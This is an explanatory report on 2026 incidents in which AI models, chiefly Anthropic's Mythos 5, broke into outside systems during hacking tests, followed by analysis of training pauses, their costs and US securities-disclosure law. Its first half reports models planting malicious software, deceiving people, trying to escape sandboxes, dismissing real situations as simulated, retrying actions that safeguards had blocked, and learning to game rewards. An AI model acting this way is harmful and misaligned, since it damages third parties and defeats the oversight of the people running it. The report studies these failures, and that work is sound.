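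Anthropic also gave the same transcripts to other Claude models and let each take one more turn. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to the package, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 always declined, while Mythos 5 declined only about 23% of the time. All of them had the same history and open connection, so the configuration can't explain the difference. But newer models weren't always more careful. At the point where the research model began attacking its neighbours, Opus 5 almost always went ahead, while the older Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time.

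Anthropic acknowledged that in all of these replays the model picks up a history that may already contain bad decisions, and may simply continue in the same way. The exact percentages are also less reliable than the differences between conditions. At the same point in the same transcript, Mythos 5 went ahead about 77% of the time in the comparison between models but about 45% in the table above. Presumably the two experiments used different definitions of going ahead.

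### The 82% figure for Mythos 5

The simulated capture-the-flag exercise can show how a model behaves from a fresh start, which replays cannot. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, the highest rate. Its harmful actions included faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person and breaking into a third party's system. The rate was 39% for Opus 4.8, the next highest, 21% for Opus 4.6, and 12% for Sonnet 5, the lowest.

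The 82% comes from this exercise, not from replays of the real incident, and is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would attack real computers. The task was impossible within the rules, and an automated auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model also wrote, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. In about three-quarters of those runs, Mythos 5 seemed to treat everything as simulated. In the rest, it took the computers to be real but decided that the people were bots or actors.

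Causing harm in a simulation is not obviously dangerous in itself if the model has correctly recognised it as a simulation. But Mythos 5 had also concluded that it was in a simulation when it was on the real internet. The comparison with other models is more informative than the rate alone, because they all faced the same kind of scenario. The exercise also set limits, while the instructions in the four incidents did not, so the lack of limits probably doesn't fully explain Mythos 5's conduct.

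The behaviour also appeared outside hacking exercises. In tests that simulated ordinary programming and data jobs in a restricted environment, Mythos 5 tried to escape in 59% of runs. Anthropic called Mythos 5 the model most likely to do this, but its chart shows a higher rate, 70%, for the older Sonnet 4.6.

### What in the training might explain it

Anthropic searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause, but it did find a decision that it now considers a mistake. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only one version's training included a small set of tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. In one such task, for example, a legitimate obstacle prevents the model from succeeding, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure.

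Anthropic doubted the quality of these tasks and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Its employees found the version without them much more usable, so that version became Mythos 5. The company now thinks dropping the tasks probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

An experiment supports this. Starting from a checkpoint midway through reinforcement learning, the researchers trained one branch on a wider set of such tasks and compared it with the finished Mythos 5. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the branch averaged about 2.8 and Mythos 5 about 4.1. The two versions in the original decision also differed in another part of their training, so that decision isolates the effect of the tasks less clearly than the later experiment does.

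Training may also have taught the models to suspect that they are in a simulation, because most of it takes place in simulated settings, where that guess is usually correct. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model used this suspicion to excuse reckless, dishonest or destructive acts. Many of these episodes involved broken computer tasks in which the intended solution was unavailable. The rate fell during training, which suggests that the rewards did not consistently encourage the behaviour.

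In August, Anthropic hypothesised that the incidents were at least partly caused by training tasks that let models cheat, known as reward hacking. It deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks and put it in a simplified simulation of OpenAI's incident. That model attacked the simulated outside company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models in the same test did. This shows that training on such tasks can lead to attacks of this kind, but not that it caused the four real ones.

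### Why the checks before release gave no warning

Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. It also had not been tracking biased reasoning closely.

Claude models had shown milder signs of such behaviour before. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 had called price-fixing unethical and then talked itself into doing it. Claude Mythos Preview had searched a computer's running programs for users' credentials. Alignment tests on the two versions of Mythos 5 had also shown a small decline in the version Anthropic chose, though it was within the range the company had seen between earlier training runs.

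Besides the audits, the January transcript was also available as evidence. It had recorded an attack on a real system before the model was finished, but nobody had read it.

METR (2026), an outside evaluator, tested Mythos 5 before the model's release in June, using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to measure what the model could do. It noticed that the model sometimes misread nuanced instructions. This evaluation was not designed to find the problem either, because it did not audit the model's willingness to cause harm.

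### No sign of deliberate escape or coordination

Anthropic found no evasion of oversight, no coordination, no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempts to hide evidence. These findings rest mainly on the transcripts, which are good evidence about visible behaviour. If a model had deleted its logs or sent instructions to another copy of itself, the transcript would probably show it.

They are weaker evidence about intent, because models don't always write down everything that influences them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers described its answer as a private note that operators would not read, and 13% of the time otherwise. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people.

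The researchers also used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into written descriptions. At 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, and at 44 of these the tool produced a description suggesting that the environment was real. The tool's descriptions sometimes contain made-up details, and Anthropic treated the result as only weakly suggestive.

The models also had little oversight to evade, because nobody was watching the runs live and the way out was already open. In a more demanding test, Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run from points where one of its product safeguards would have blocked an action. The model often tried to get around the block with a similar action and was usually blocked again. Anthropic saw only simple variations and no attacks on the safeguard itself, but these attempts make the absence of evasion in the original runs less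 reassuring.

Copies of a model can choose the same victim even if they never communicate, because they reason in the same way. All four Opus 4.7 runs attacked the same company, and the model found accounts in the company's systems with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left.

### Cases with a different set-up

The UK AI Security Institute's test is the closest thing to a check on the configuration explanation. Mythos 5 had internet access by design in that test, so an accidental connection can't explain the unauthorised actions it took. But the test was a hacking exercise without the usual safeguards, so it provides little evidence about ordinary use.

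Anthropic later built the UK case into the simulated exercise that produced the 82% figure. Among other things, the exercise tests whether a model tries to deceive people who review code. Such deception does not appear in Anthropic's accounts of the four incidents, so this part of the exercise probably comes from the UK case. If so, Mythos 5 engaged in a kind of deception there that Anthropic did not report in its own tests.

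On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal.

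These acts were much milder than the break-ins, but they bear on Anthropic's public claim a month earlier that the misaligned behaviour in the four incidents was unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Submitting a false police tip isn't hacking, and some of the October cases came from the company's internal use.

OpenAI's case also differs in that its models had to break out of a sealed environment, using a previously unknown flaw. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A legal advocacy group sued OpenAI on 29 September, as Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The group alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-access law and wants a court order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems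 without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies.

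Too many companies were involved for a single misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, or one bad decision in training Mythos 5, to explain the wider pattern. But most of the break-ins happened in the same unusual situation, in which a company tells a capable model to hack something and removes the safeguards that would normally stop it, so they are weak evidence of how often a model would do the same for an ordinary customer.

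### METR's investigation

METR's agreement with Anthropic, announced on 9 September, gives METR wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents. It also lets METR talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR needed.

According to The Decoder, METR had already said that such an investigation should establish what underlying "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and the conditions of use produced them. Anthropic's own evidence is weakest on these questions.

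The early-November report that Ortutay mentioned on 30 November is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It is separate from the incident investigation. METR published it on 5 November, just after the investigation's first eight weeks would have ended if they began on the day of the announcement.

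A METR review from October is also easy to confuse with the investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August.

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or remove parts of it, but removed nothing. From the November study, it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions. In September, Anthropic did not say whether it would have similar rights over the findings on the four incidents.

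METR does not appear to have published those findings yet. Its front page on 5 December featured its investigation of the OpenAI case but nothing on Anthropic's four, and its *Updates* page listed no report on them in late November. The front page shows only a selection of METR's work, so a report could exist elsewhere.

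## Which training was stopped or delayed, and why?

Anthropic disclosed three interruptions to its training between August and November 2026. According to its filing, it started pretraining a new model more than a month late to protect the weights from theft. After the security incidents, it stopped some reinforcement learning and its hacking tests for several weeks. On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced that pretraining of the next model would begin in January instead of November.

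Only the stoppage after the incidents was a halt, because it interrupted training already running. In the other two cases, Anthropic started training late.

The filing gives weight theft as the reason for the training delay, and Radar Digital reported the break-ins as a separate disclosure. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) put the "pause" and the break-ins in one headline, which could easily lead readers to think that one caused the other.

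### The delay in the filing

The prospectus described the delayed model as a new frontier base model, according to EconoTimes. A base model has been through pretraining but no further training.

Anthropic gave no date for the delay, but the most likely time is during a company-wide security effort in the spring. In its August post, Anthropic wrote that in early April it had put strengthening its defences ahead of other work, including research where necessary. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off pretraining and reinforcement learning, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. A delay of more than a month to protect model weights would fit that period well, but this timing is a guess because the post doesn't mention a delay.

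### Why protect the weights before pretraining begins?

A company can't recall a model's weights once they are stolen. The thief can also train the copy further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. A copy stolen during pretraining would need less of this work, because developers mostly teach a model to refuse such requests later.

The weights are exposed from early in the run because they sit on the machines that do the training, and a thief could copy any saved checkpoint. If the company added protection halfway through, the earlier checkpoints would already have been at risk. It would also have to change network and access rules on a live system, which could interrupt the run.

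In the April effort, Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights, which leaves fewer useful logins for an attacker to steal. It also set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, so an intruder who reached the weights would still need a way to get very large files out. Internal services now have to verify each other's identity before they communicate, so an attacker who takes over one can't simply request data from another.

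Anthropic said it took these steps partly because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It was also worried about its own models hacking their way out of its systems.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mentioned unconfirmed rumours that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. Then, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This was a further reason for concern, because a thief who copied such a model might get abilities that no customer has.

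Anthropic's rules on weight security are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document first published in 2023. Through 2025, the policy based the required protection on what a model could do. In May 2025 Anthropic applied a level of protection called ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 was meant to stop most attackers, such as criminal groups, but not the best-equipped state hackers. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It loosened its commitment to hold a model back whenever the required safeguards were missing, and relied more on published goals and regular risk reports.

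The delay announced in November seems to go beyond what the policy required. Amodei wrote that the company had "recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation than it had at the time. The paragraph announcing this gives no measurable test, so it will be hard for outsiders to judge in January whether Anthropic has met the standard.

### What stopped after the incidents

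After the break-ins, Anthropic could no longer assume that its test environments were sealed, so it paused outside firms' hacking tests of pre-release models and, briefly, its own. It didn't date the pause in its August post, but its search for affected transcripts began on 23 July, so the tests probably stopped at about that time. Both kinds of test were running again by 31 August.

During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. It then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved its riskiest hacking environments to stronger isolation. Its automated review of recent internal tests found several faulty configurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in to an outside system.

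The higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for pre-release models remained paused for several weeks. Adding a monitoring classifier to training is harder than adding one to a test, because a model that repeatedly encounters it may learn to evade it. Anthropic modified its classifier to avoid encouraging this. By the end of August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed human review and others needed a newer version of the classifier. Anthropic did not say how much of its training the pause had affected.

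Anthropic had also interrupted reinforcement learning earlier in the year, for reasons unrelated to break-ins. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats to its answers to exploit a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits and changed the training environments.

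In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month because it was producing environments faster than its systems could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and returned them to use only after they had been repaired. The freeze is easy to confuse with the training delay described in the filing, which lasted about as long, but the freeze applied to changes in the environments, and Anthropic did not say that training itself had stopped.

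### The delay announced on 30 November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation to slow the development of frontier AI and described steps that Anthropic was already taking. One was to delay the next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. In the passage, which StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei said that the delay was not caused by a safety or security incident, or by any credible concern that one had occurred. Anthropic could extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to Ortutay.

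Nolan reported that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees indefinitely from the teams that build and run its models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were to follow.

This is probably a different delay from the one in the filing, although both concerned weight security. The filing became public on 26 October, before the November start date, and EconoTimes reported that the filing's delay had already happened. But Anthropic has named neither model, and an early account of the same decision could have been worded similarly.

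The model delayed in November hadn't begun pretraining, so there was nothing yet to release or use. Several outlets still described the delay as one to a release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that the company would postpone the model's public release and limit its use by employees.

The confusion is understandable because the essay also describes delays to finished models. Amodei wrote, in a passage that Johnson quoted, that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that block misuse. It had also restricted one model's use inside the company while it continued testing. Eadicicco (2026) led with this release pause in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but it is separate from the pretraining delay. Rojas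 (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the pretraining delay leaves the current models on sale.

| What Anthropic stopped or delayed | Had it begun? | Length | Stated reason | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining of an unnamed base model | No | More than a month | Protection against weight theft | Prospectus, as reported by EconoTimes |
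| Hacking tests of pre-release models | Yes | Brief for internal tests; not stated for outside ones | Repair of containment and monitoring | Anthropic, August |
| Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Yes | Several weeks, longer for some environments | Installation of a monitor and review of environments | Anthropic, August |
| Pretraining of the next model | No | At least six weeks, November to January | Weight security and alignment | Amodei, November |

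### What does a month's delay cost?

Anthropic depends heavily on new models. Mowshowitz put its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. That agrees, within rounding, with the nine-month total of $33.2 billion that EconoTimes took from the prospectus, less the $16.3 billion of the first half. Models released in the previous six months reportedly brought in more than 80% of the quarter's revenue:

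- 80% of $16.8 billion is about $13.4 billion a quarter.
- $13.4 billion divided by three is about $4.5 billion a month.

At least $4.5 billion a month therefore came from recent models. A month's delay would probably cost Anthropic less than that, because it keeps earning revenue from the models already on sale when pretraining starts late. Much of the revenue from a new model also comes from customers who switched from an older Claude model, and most of them would presumably have kept paying for the old one.

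The loss is the extra revenue the new model would have earned in the meantime. If, for illustration, the model would have raised Anthropic's total revenue of about $5.6 billion a month by a fifth, a month's delay would cost about $1.1 billion and six weeks about $1.5 billion. Some of that revenue might be delayed rather than lost, and the company would also put off the expense of training.

The loss from a delay grows if a competitor releases a comparable model first. Willison (2026) quoted the policy writer Dean Ball in June on restrictions on the sale of models that developers have already paid to train. Ball argued that developers recover much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before competition lowers margins, so every week of delay cuts into that period. A developer that delays before pretraining, by contrast, hasn't yet spent most of that money and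 can use the computers for something else.

According to Amodei, the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A six-week delay is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over Chinese models. Ortutay cited METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. By that measure, six weeks of work now brings about as much improvement as twelve weeks did then.

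### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped training twice in the same period, both times after a problem. Kahn (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had given details of a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning after its models attacked Hugging Face. According to Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had also for months been training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and discovered this only after the attack.

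The next pause was shorter but broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its November post *Managing frontier AI risk*.

Both were halts, like Anthropic's stoppage of reinforcement learning in the summer. They add up to about three and a half weeks, compared with at least six weeks for the delay Amodei announced in November. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thought OpenAI had slowed about as much as Anthropic. That could be right if restarting took time. A week lost mid-run is also probably more disruptive than a week's wait beforehand, when managers can plan other work for the staff and machines.

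### Caution or ordinary scheduling?

Amodei cites Anthropic's record as proof of good faith, writing that it has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Economists would call this a costly signal, meaning an action that requires too much sacrifice for someone who was only pretending. A training delay counts as one only if the company gave up something that a less cautious company would have kept.

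Another commenter on the LessWrong post, Archimedes, doubted that it did. Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and was going to spend the time and computing power on their later training anyway. Nothing Anthropic has published rules this out. The company had not announced a November start in advance, so outsiders have only Amodei's word for the original date. Anthropic's other research and development also continues during the delay, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) noted.

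The staff moves are harder to explain as scheduling, because a company waiting for a convenient moment to begin pretraining has no obvious reason to take more than 100 people off the teams that build and run its models. RogerDearnaley cited these moves as a further disadvantage to the company. Jacob Young, another commenter on the post, argued that a fake delay would probably lead someone to blow the whistle, since Amodei had announced it so publicly.

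But Anthropic also benefits from being seen as cautious. In the same essay, Amodei describes job candidates who chose the company because of a particular responsible practice, and says that customers and the media sometimes respond similarly. Fortune (2026) observed in September that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers. Anthropic's shares also rose on the day of the announcement. If caution attracts employees, customers and investors, even a company that cared little about safety might accept a six-week delay.

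That objection applies less to the training delay disclosed in the S-1. The delay doesn't seem to have been public before the filing, so it can't have done much for the company's reputation when it happened. But a company that cared only about profit would also have reason to protect its weights. The summer halt is even weaker evidence, because Anthropic had little choice after the break-ins.

Mowshowitz had concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and wanted any pacing to apply to the whole industry. The November delay is a modest exception. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives what seems a fair assessment of the company's record, which is that it sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a decision in ways that aren't obvious from outside.

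Even a sincere delay may be too short to matter much. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China. Anthropic has committed only to trying a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on more capable successors, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei suggested that the law he wants should require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

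The decision due in January will be a better test of Anthropic's caution, because the new start date will be public by then and a further postponement would be much harder to attribute to the company's normal schedule.

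## What does the law require a prospectus to say about such events?

American law requires a prospectus to describe the material risks of buying the shares, though no securities rule specifically requires an AI company to report that its models broke into other people's computers. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A company that leaves out a material fact may have to compensate its investors, even if the omission was an honest mistake. Anthropic had already published the four incidents, so repeating them in the prospectus did it little further harm. If it had omitted them and the share price had fallen, shareholders might have been able to sue.

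### The risk-factor rule

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on the contents of filings, requires companies to discuss the "material factors" that make the shares speculative or risky. The company must explain concisely how each risk affects it. The discussion must be in plain English and come near the front of the prospectus, according to FindLaw's *(Item 105) Risk factors*. Risks that could apply to any company go at the end of the discussion, under a separate heading.

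Until 2020 the rule called for the "most significant" risk factors. The National Law Review explained that the SEC changed the wording to get discussions that were more specific to each company and perhaps shorter. Anthropic's risk factor section is 90 pages long, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Any section over 15 pages needs a summary of no more than two pages, so the company also had to choose which risks to show people who would read only the summary.

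Past incidents matter under Item 105 because they help investors judge how likely a risk is, but the rule doesn't require a company to list them. Another SEC rule, Rule 408, requires a company to add any material information needed to keep the rest of the document from misleading readers.

### Who pays if the prospectus is wrong?

Investors' main remedy is Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 (*Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*), which lets them sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact, or left out one that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. Section 12(a)(2) of the same act covers the prospectus and anything the sellers said aloud, such as answers at an investor presentation. Investors can also sue under Rule 10b-5, the general ban on securities fraud, but they have to prove much more.

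| | Section 11 | Section 12(a)(2) | Rule 10b-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statements covered | Registration statement | Prospectus and oral sales statements | Any statement connected with buying or selling shares |
| Who may have to pay | The company, its directors, other signers, the underwriters, and experts for their own parts | Whoever offered or sold the shares | Whoever made the statement |
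| Fault | None needed for the company; the others can defend themselves by showing a reasonable investigation | The seller can show reasonable care | Intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness |
| What the investor recovers | The fall from the price paid, counting no more than the offering price | The price paid plus interest, in return for the shares | Usually the loss that the false statement caused |

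Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83, including the underwriters' option. Under Section 11, investors could therefore recover up to about $1.1 billion for each dollar the share price fell because of a misstatement, and at most $93.5 billion in total. Those who paid more than $83 once trading began can claim only for the part of the fall below $83. Anthropic could reduce the damages by proving that part of the fall had another cause. The seven companies that bought shares privately would normally have to rely on other law, because Sections 11 and 12(a)(2) protect buyers in public offerings.

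Omissions are also riskier in a registration statement than in other company disclosures. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company doesn't violate Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements just by saying nothing about a subject. The Court contrasted this with Section 11, which can make a company liable for leaving out required information.

However, an investor who knew about the omitted fact when buying can't recover under either section. Anyone who had read Anthropic's September assessment before buying would therefore lose a claim that the prospectus left out the break-ins. Most small investors had presumably not read the assessment.

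Courts judge the registration statement as of the day it took effect, 18 November, so Anthropic had to update it for anything material that happened before then. Twelve days later, Amodei announced the delay to the next model's pretraining. He said only that the decision was recent, so Anthropic may have made it before 18 November. If it did, its duty to mention the delay in the prospectus would depend on how important the delay was to investors and what the final version already said about such delays.

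### How courts decide what is material

The usual definition of a material fact comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway*, a 1976 Supreme Court case. An omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have thought it significantly changed the "total mix" of available information. The Court didn't want to set the standard too low, because managers afraid of lawsuits might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

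This definition is easy to apply to an event with a known effect, but harder to apply to one that may never happen. The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with that problem in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks while it was meeting with Combustion Engineering, which later bought it. Shareholders who had sold before the merger was announced sued, saying that the denials had kept the share price down.

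Basic argued that merger talks are immaterial until the companies agree on a price and structure. The Court rejected this rule and held that courts should weigh the probability of the event against its magnitude for the company. An unlikely event can therefore be material if its effect on the company would be large enough.

The Court also held that a company's reasons for secrecy don't affect whether a fact is material, though they may affect whether the company has a duty to disclose it at that moment. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for not naming the model whose training it delayed, but those reasons wouldn't make the delay less important to an investor.

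The malicious software package that Claude Mythos 5 published shows how the test might work. The incident probably cost Anthropic very little directly. Even $10 million would have been about 0.06% of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

But an investor would also want to know what the incident implied about future ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an investor saw a 1% chance of a model causing a disaster that wiped out a quarter of Anthropic's value, and that reading about the package raised this estimate to 2%:

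- A quarter of $1.5 trillion is $375 billion.
- At 1%, the expected loss is $3.75 billion. At 2%, it is $7.5 billion.
- The difference of $3.75 billion is about 21 cents on an $83 share.

Few people would change their minds over 21 cents a share. If the estimate rose to 10%, the difference would be about $1.87 a share, which is harder to dismiss. Judges and juries don't do this arithmetic, and nobody knows the true probabilities. Still, the arithmetic suggests that the number of infected systems matters less to an investor than the reason for the model's actions. Mythos 5's reasoning had included an objection and then rejected it, which makes a repeat more likely than if the model had been given wrong information. Anthropic has also released Mythos 5 as a product, so doubts about its behaviour could affect sales.

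For these reasons, the incident was probably material, especially together with the other three, but a court could reasonably disagree. Anthropic could also have argued that the incidents were already part of the total mix of information, since it had published them and the press had covered them. Courts accept that argument in principle, but often leave the question of whether the information was prominent enough for trial. The argument would have been much weaker for the training delay, which the public apparently hadn't known about.

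### When a risk has already happened

A warning that something "could" happen may mislead investors if it has already happened. Two decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, are particularly relevant to a San Francisco company.

The earlier one, *In re Alphabet* (2021), concerned Google's social network, Google+. In March 2018 Google discovered that a software flaw had exposed users' private profile data for about three years. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned in its annual report that such problems could damage the business. In two quarterly reports after the discovery, it told investors that its risk factors hadn't materially changed. Alphabet's share price fell when the Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw that October.

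Alphabet pointed out that it had fixed the flaw before filing the quarterly reports. The court still allowed the shareholders' claim to proceed, because the fix didn't remove the risk of damage to the company's reputation or of action by regulators. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle. Anthropic was in a similar position in October 2026, because it had repaired its test environments but customers and regulators could still react to what had happened in them.

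*In re Facebook* (2023) went further. Facebook's annual report for 2016 warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data and that this could harm its business. The company had known since 2015 that a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had improperly obtained many users' data. Facebook argued that the warning was accurate because the harm to its business hadn't yet occurred. Two of the three judges held instead that presenting the misuse as hypothetical could mislead investors even if nobody yet knew how much it would hurt the company.

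Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court, which agreed in June 2024 to decide whether a company must disclose a past event that poses no known threat of future harm to its business. The justices heard arguments that November but then dismissed the case, saying only that they should not have taken it. The Ninth Circuit's decision therefore stands, but there is no nationwide ruling. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, took a narrower view in an unpublished 2015 decision, *Bondali v. Yum! Brands*.

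Both Ninth Circuit decisions came before trial, so neither established that the company had deceived anyone. They also dealt with claims about regular reports under Rule 10b-5. Shareholders would have an easier case over a prospectus, because Section 11 doesn't require them to show that the company meant to mislead them.

The SEC has brought similar cases. In October 2024 the technology company Unisys agreed to pay $4 million after the SEC accused it of describing cyberattacks as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions into its systems.

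After July 2026, Anthropic would have taken a considerable legal risk by warning that its models "could" enter outside systems without adding that some already had. A prospectus that implied the four break-ins were the only times its models had acted improperly on the real internet would carry the same risk, given the milder cases Anthropic disclosed on 9 October, including the false police tip.

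### Predictions get less protection in a first offering

In 1995, Congress created a safe harbor for companies' predictions. A company can defeat a private lawsuit over a forward-looking statement if it labelled the statement as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings, or if the investor fails to prove that the people responsible knew the statement was false.

Anthropic couldn't rely on the safe harbor for forward-looking statements in its prospectus. *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, in the U.S. Code, excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering and covers only companies that already report to the SEC. The SEC can change these limits by rule.

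Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) lists two other defences that remain available. The SEC's Rule 175 protects predictions made in good faith and on a reasonable basis. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, which judges developed, specific warnings next to a prediction can keep it from being misleading. None of these defences covers statements about the past, such as how many models broke into outside systems.

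A company selling shares for the first time therefore has a reason to say a lot about what might go wrong and little about what it expects to achieve. Amanda Rose, a law professor, argued in a letter to the SEC that the exclusion stops nearly all public disclosure of management's projections in such offerings, and that this harms investors. The exclusion would have given Anthropic a reason not to state a release date for the model it had delayed.

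The safe harbor generally becomes available after listing. It covers statements about plans for future operations, such as Amodei's statement that pretraining would begin in January. If anyone sued over that statement, a court might first have to decide whether an essay published eleven days after trading began was still connected with the offering.

### Reporting incidents after the listing

Anthropic now has to file annual and quarterly reports, which must update its risk factors. Its first annual report will be due by the end of March 2027 if its financial year ends in December. It also has to report certain events promptly on a separate form, the 8-K.

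Item 1.05 of that form requires a company to describe the nature, scope and timing of a material cybersecurity incident and its likely effect on the business. DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (2025) explains that the deadline is four business days after the company decides the incident is material, not after it happens or comes to light. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. If the January break-in had happened at a listed company, the four-day period would not have started during the seven months or so when nobody had noticed the break-in.

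The rule was written with attacks on the reporting company in mind. The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence "on or conducted through a registrant's information systems" that jeopardises those systems or the information in them. The registrant is the reporting company. If a model uses its developer's machines to attack a third party, the attack arguably meets the first half of the definition, and the SEC has said that an accident can count as unauthorised. The second half is harder to meet, because the attack endangers the third party's systems and data.

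On the most natural reading, Item 1.05 wouldn't have covered the four break-ins, because the test machines had no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems. It would be more likely to apply if a model escaped through the company's internal network and exposed customer data or model weights. A listed company whose systems were broken into might have to report it if the damage were material to its own business. Anthropic could also report an incident voluntarily on the same form, and might still have to discuss a material one in its next regular report.

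In May 2025 five banking and securities associations petitioned the SEC to rescind even the existing requirement, Item 1.05. They argued, among other things, that public reports conflict with confidential ones meant to protect critical infrastructure. The *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S K*, from the securities industry association SIFMA and allied groups, cited the petition in April 2026. The SEC does not appear to have proposed a repeal.

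### What has the SEC said about AI?

SEC staff must have commented on Anthropic's drafts, but their letters were not yet due for publication in early December. The agency releases such letters no sooner than 20 business days after a registration statement takes effect, so the earliest date is about 17 December. The letters may show whether the staff asked for more detail about the break-ins or the training delay.

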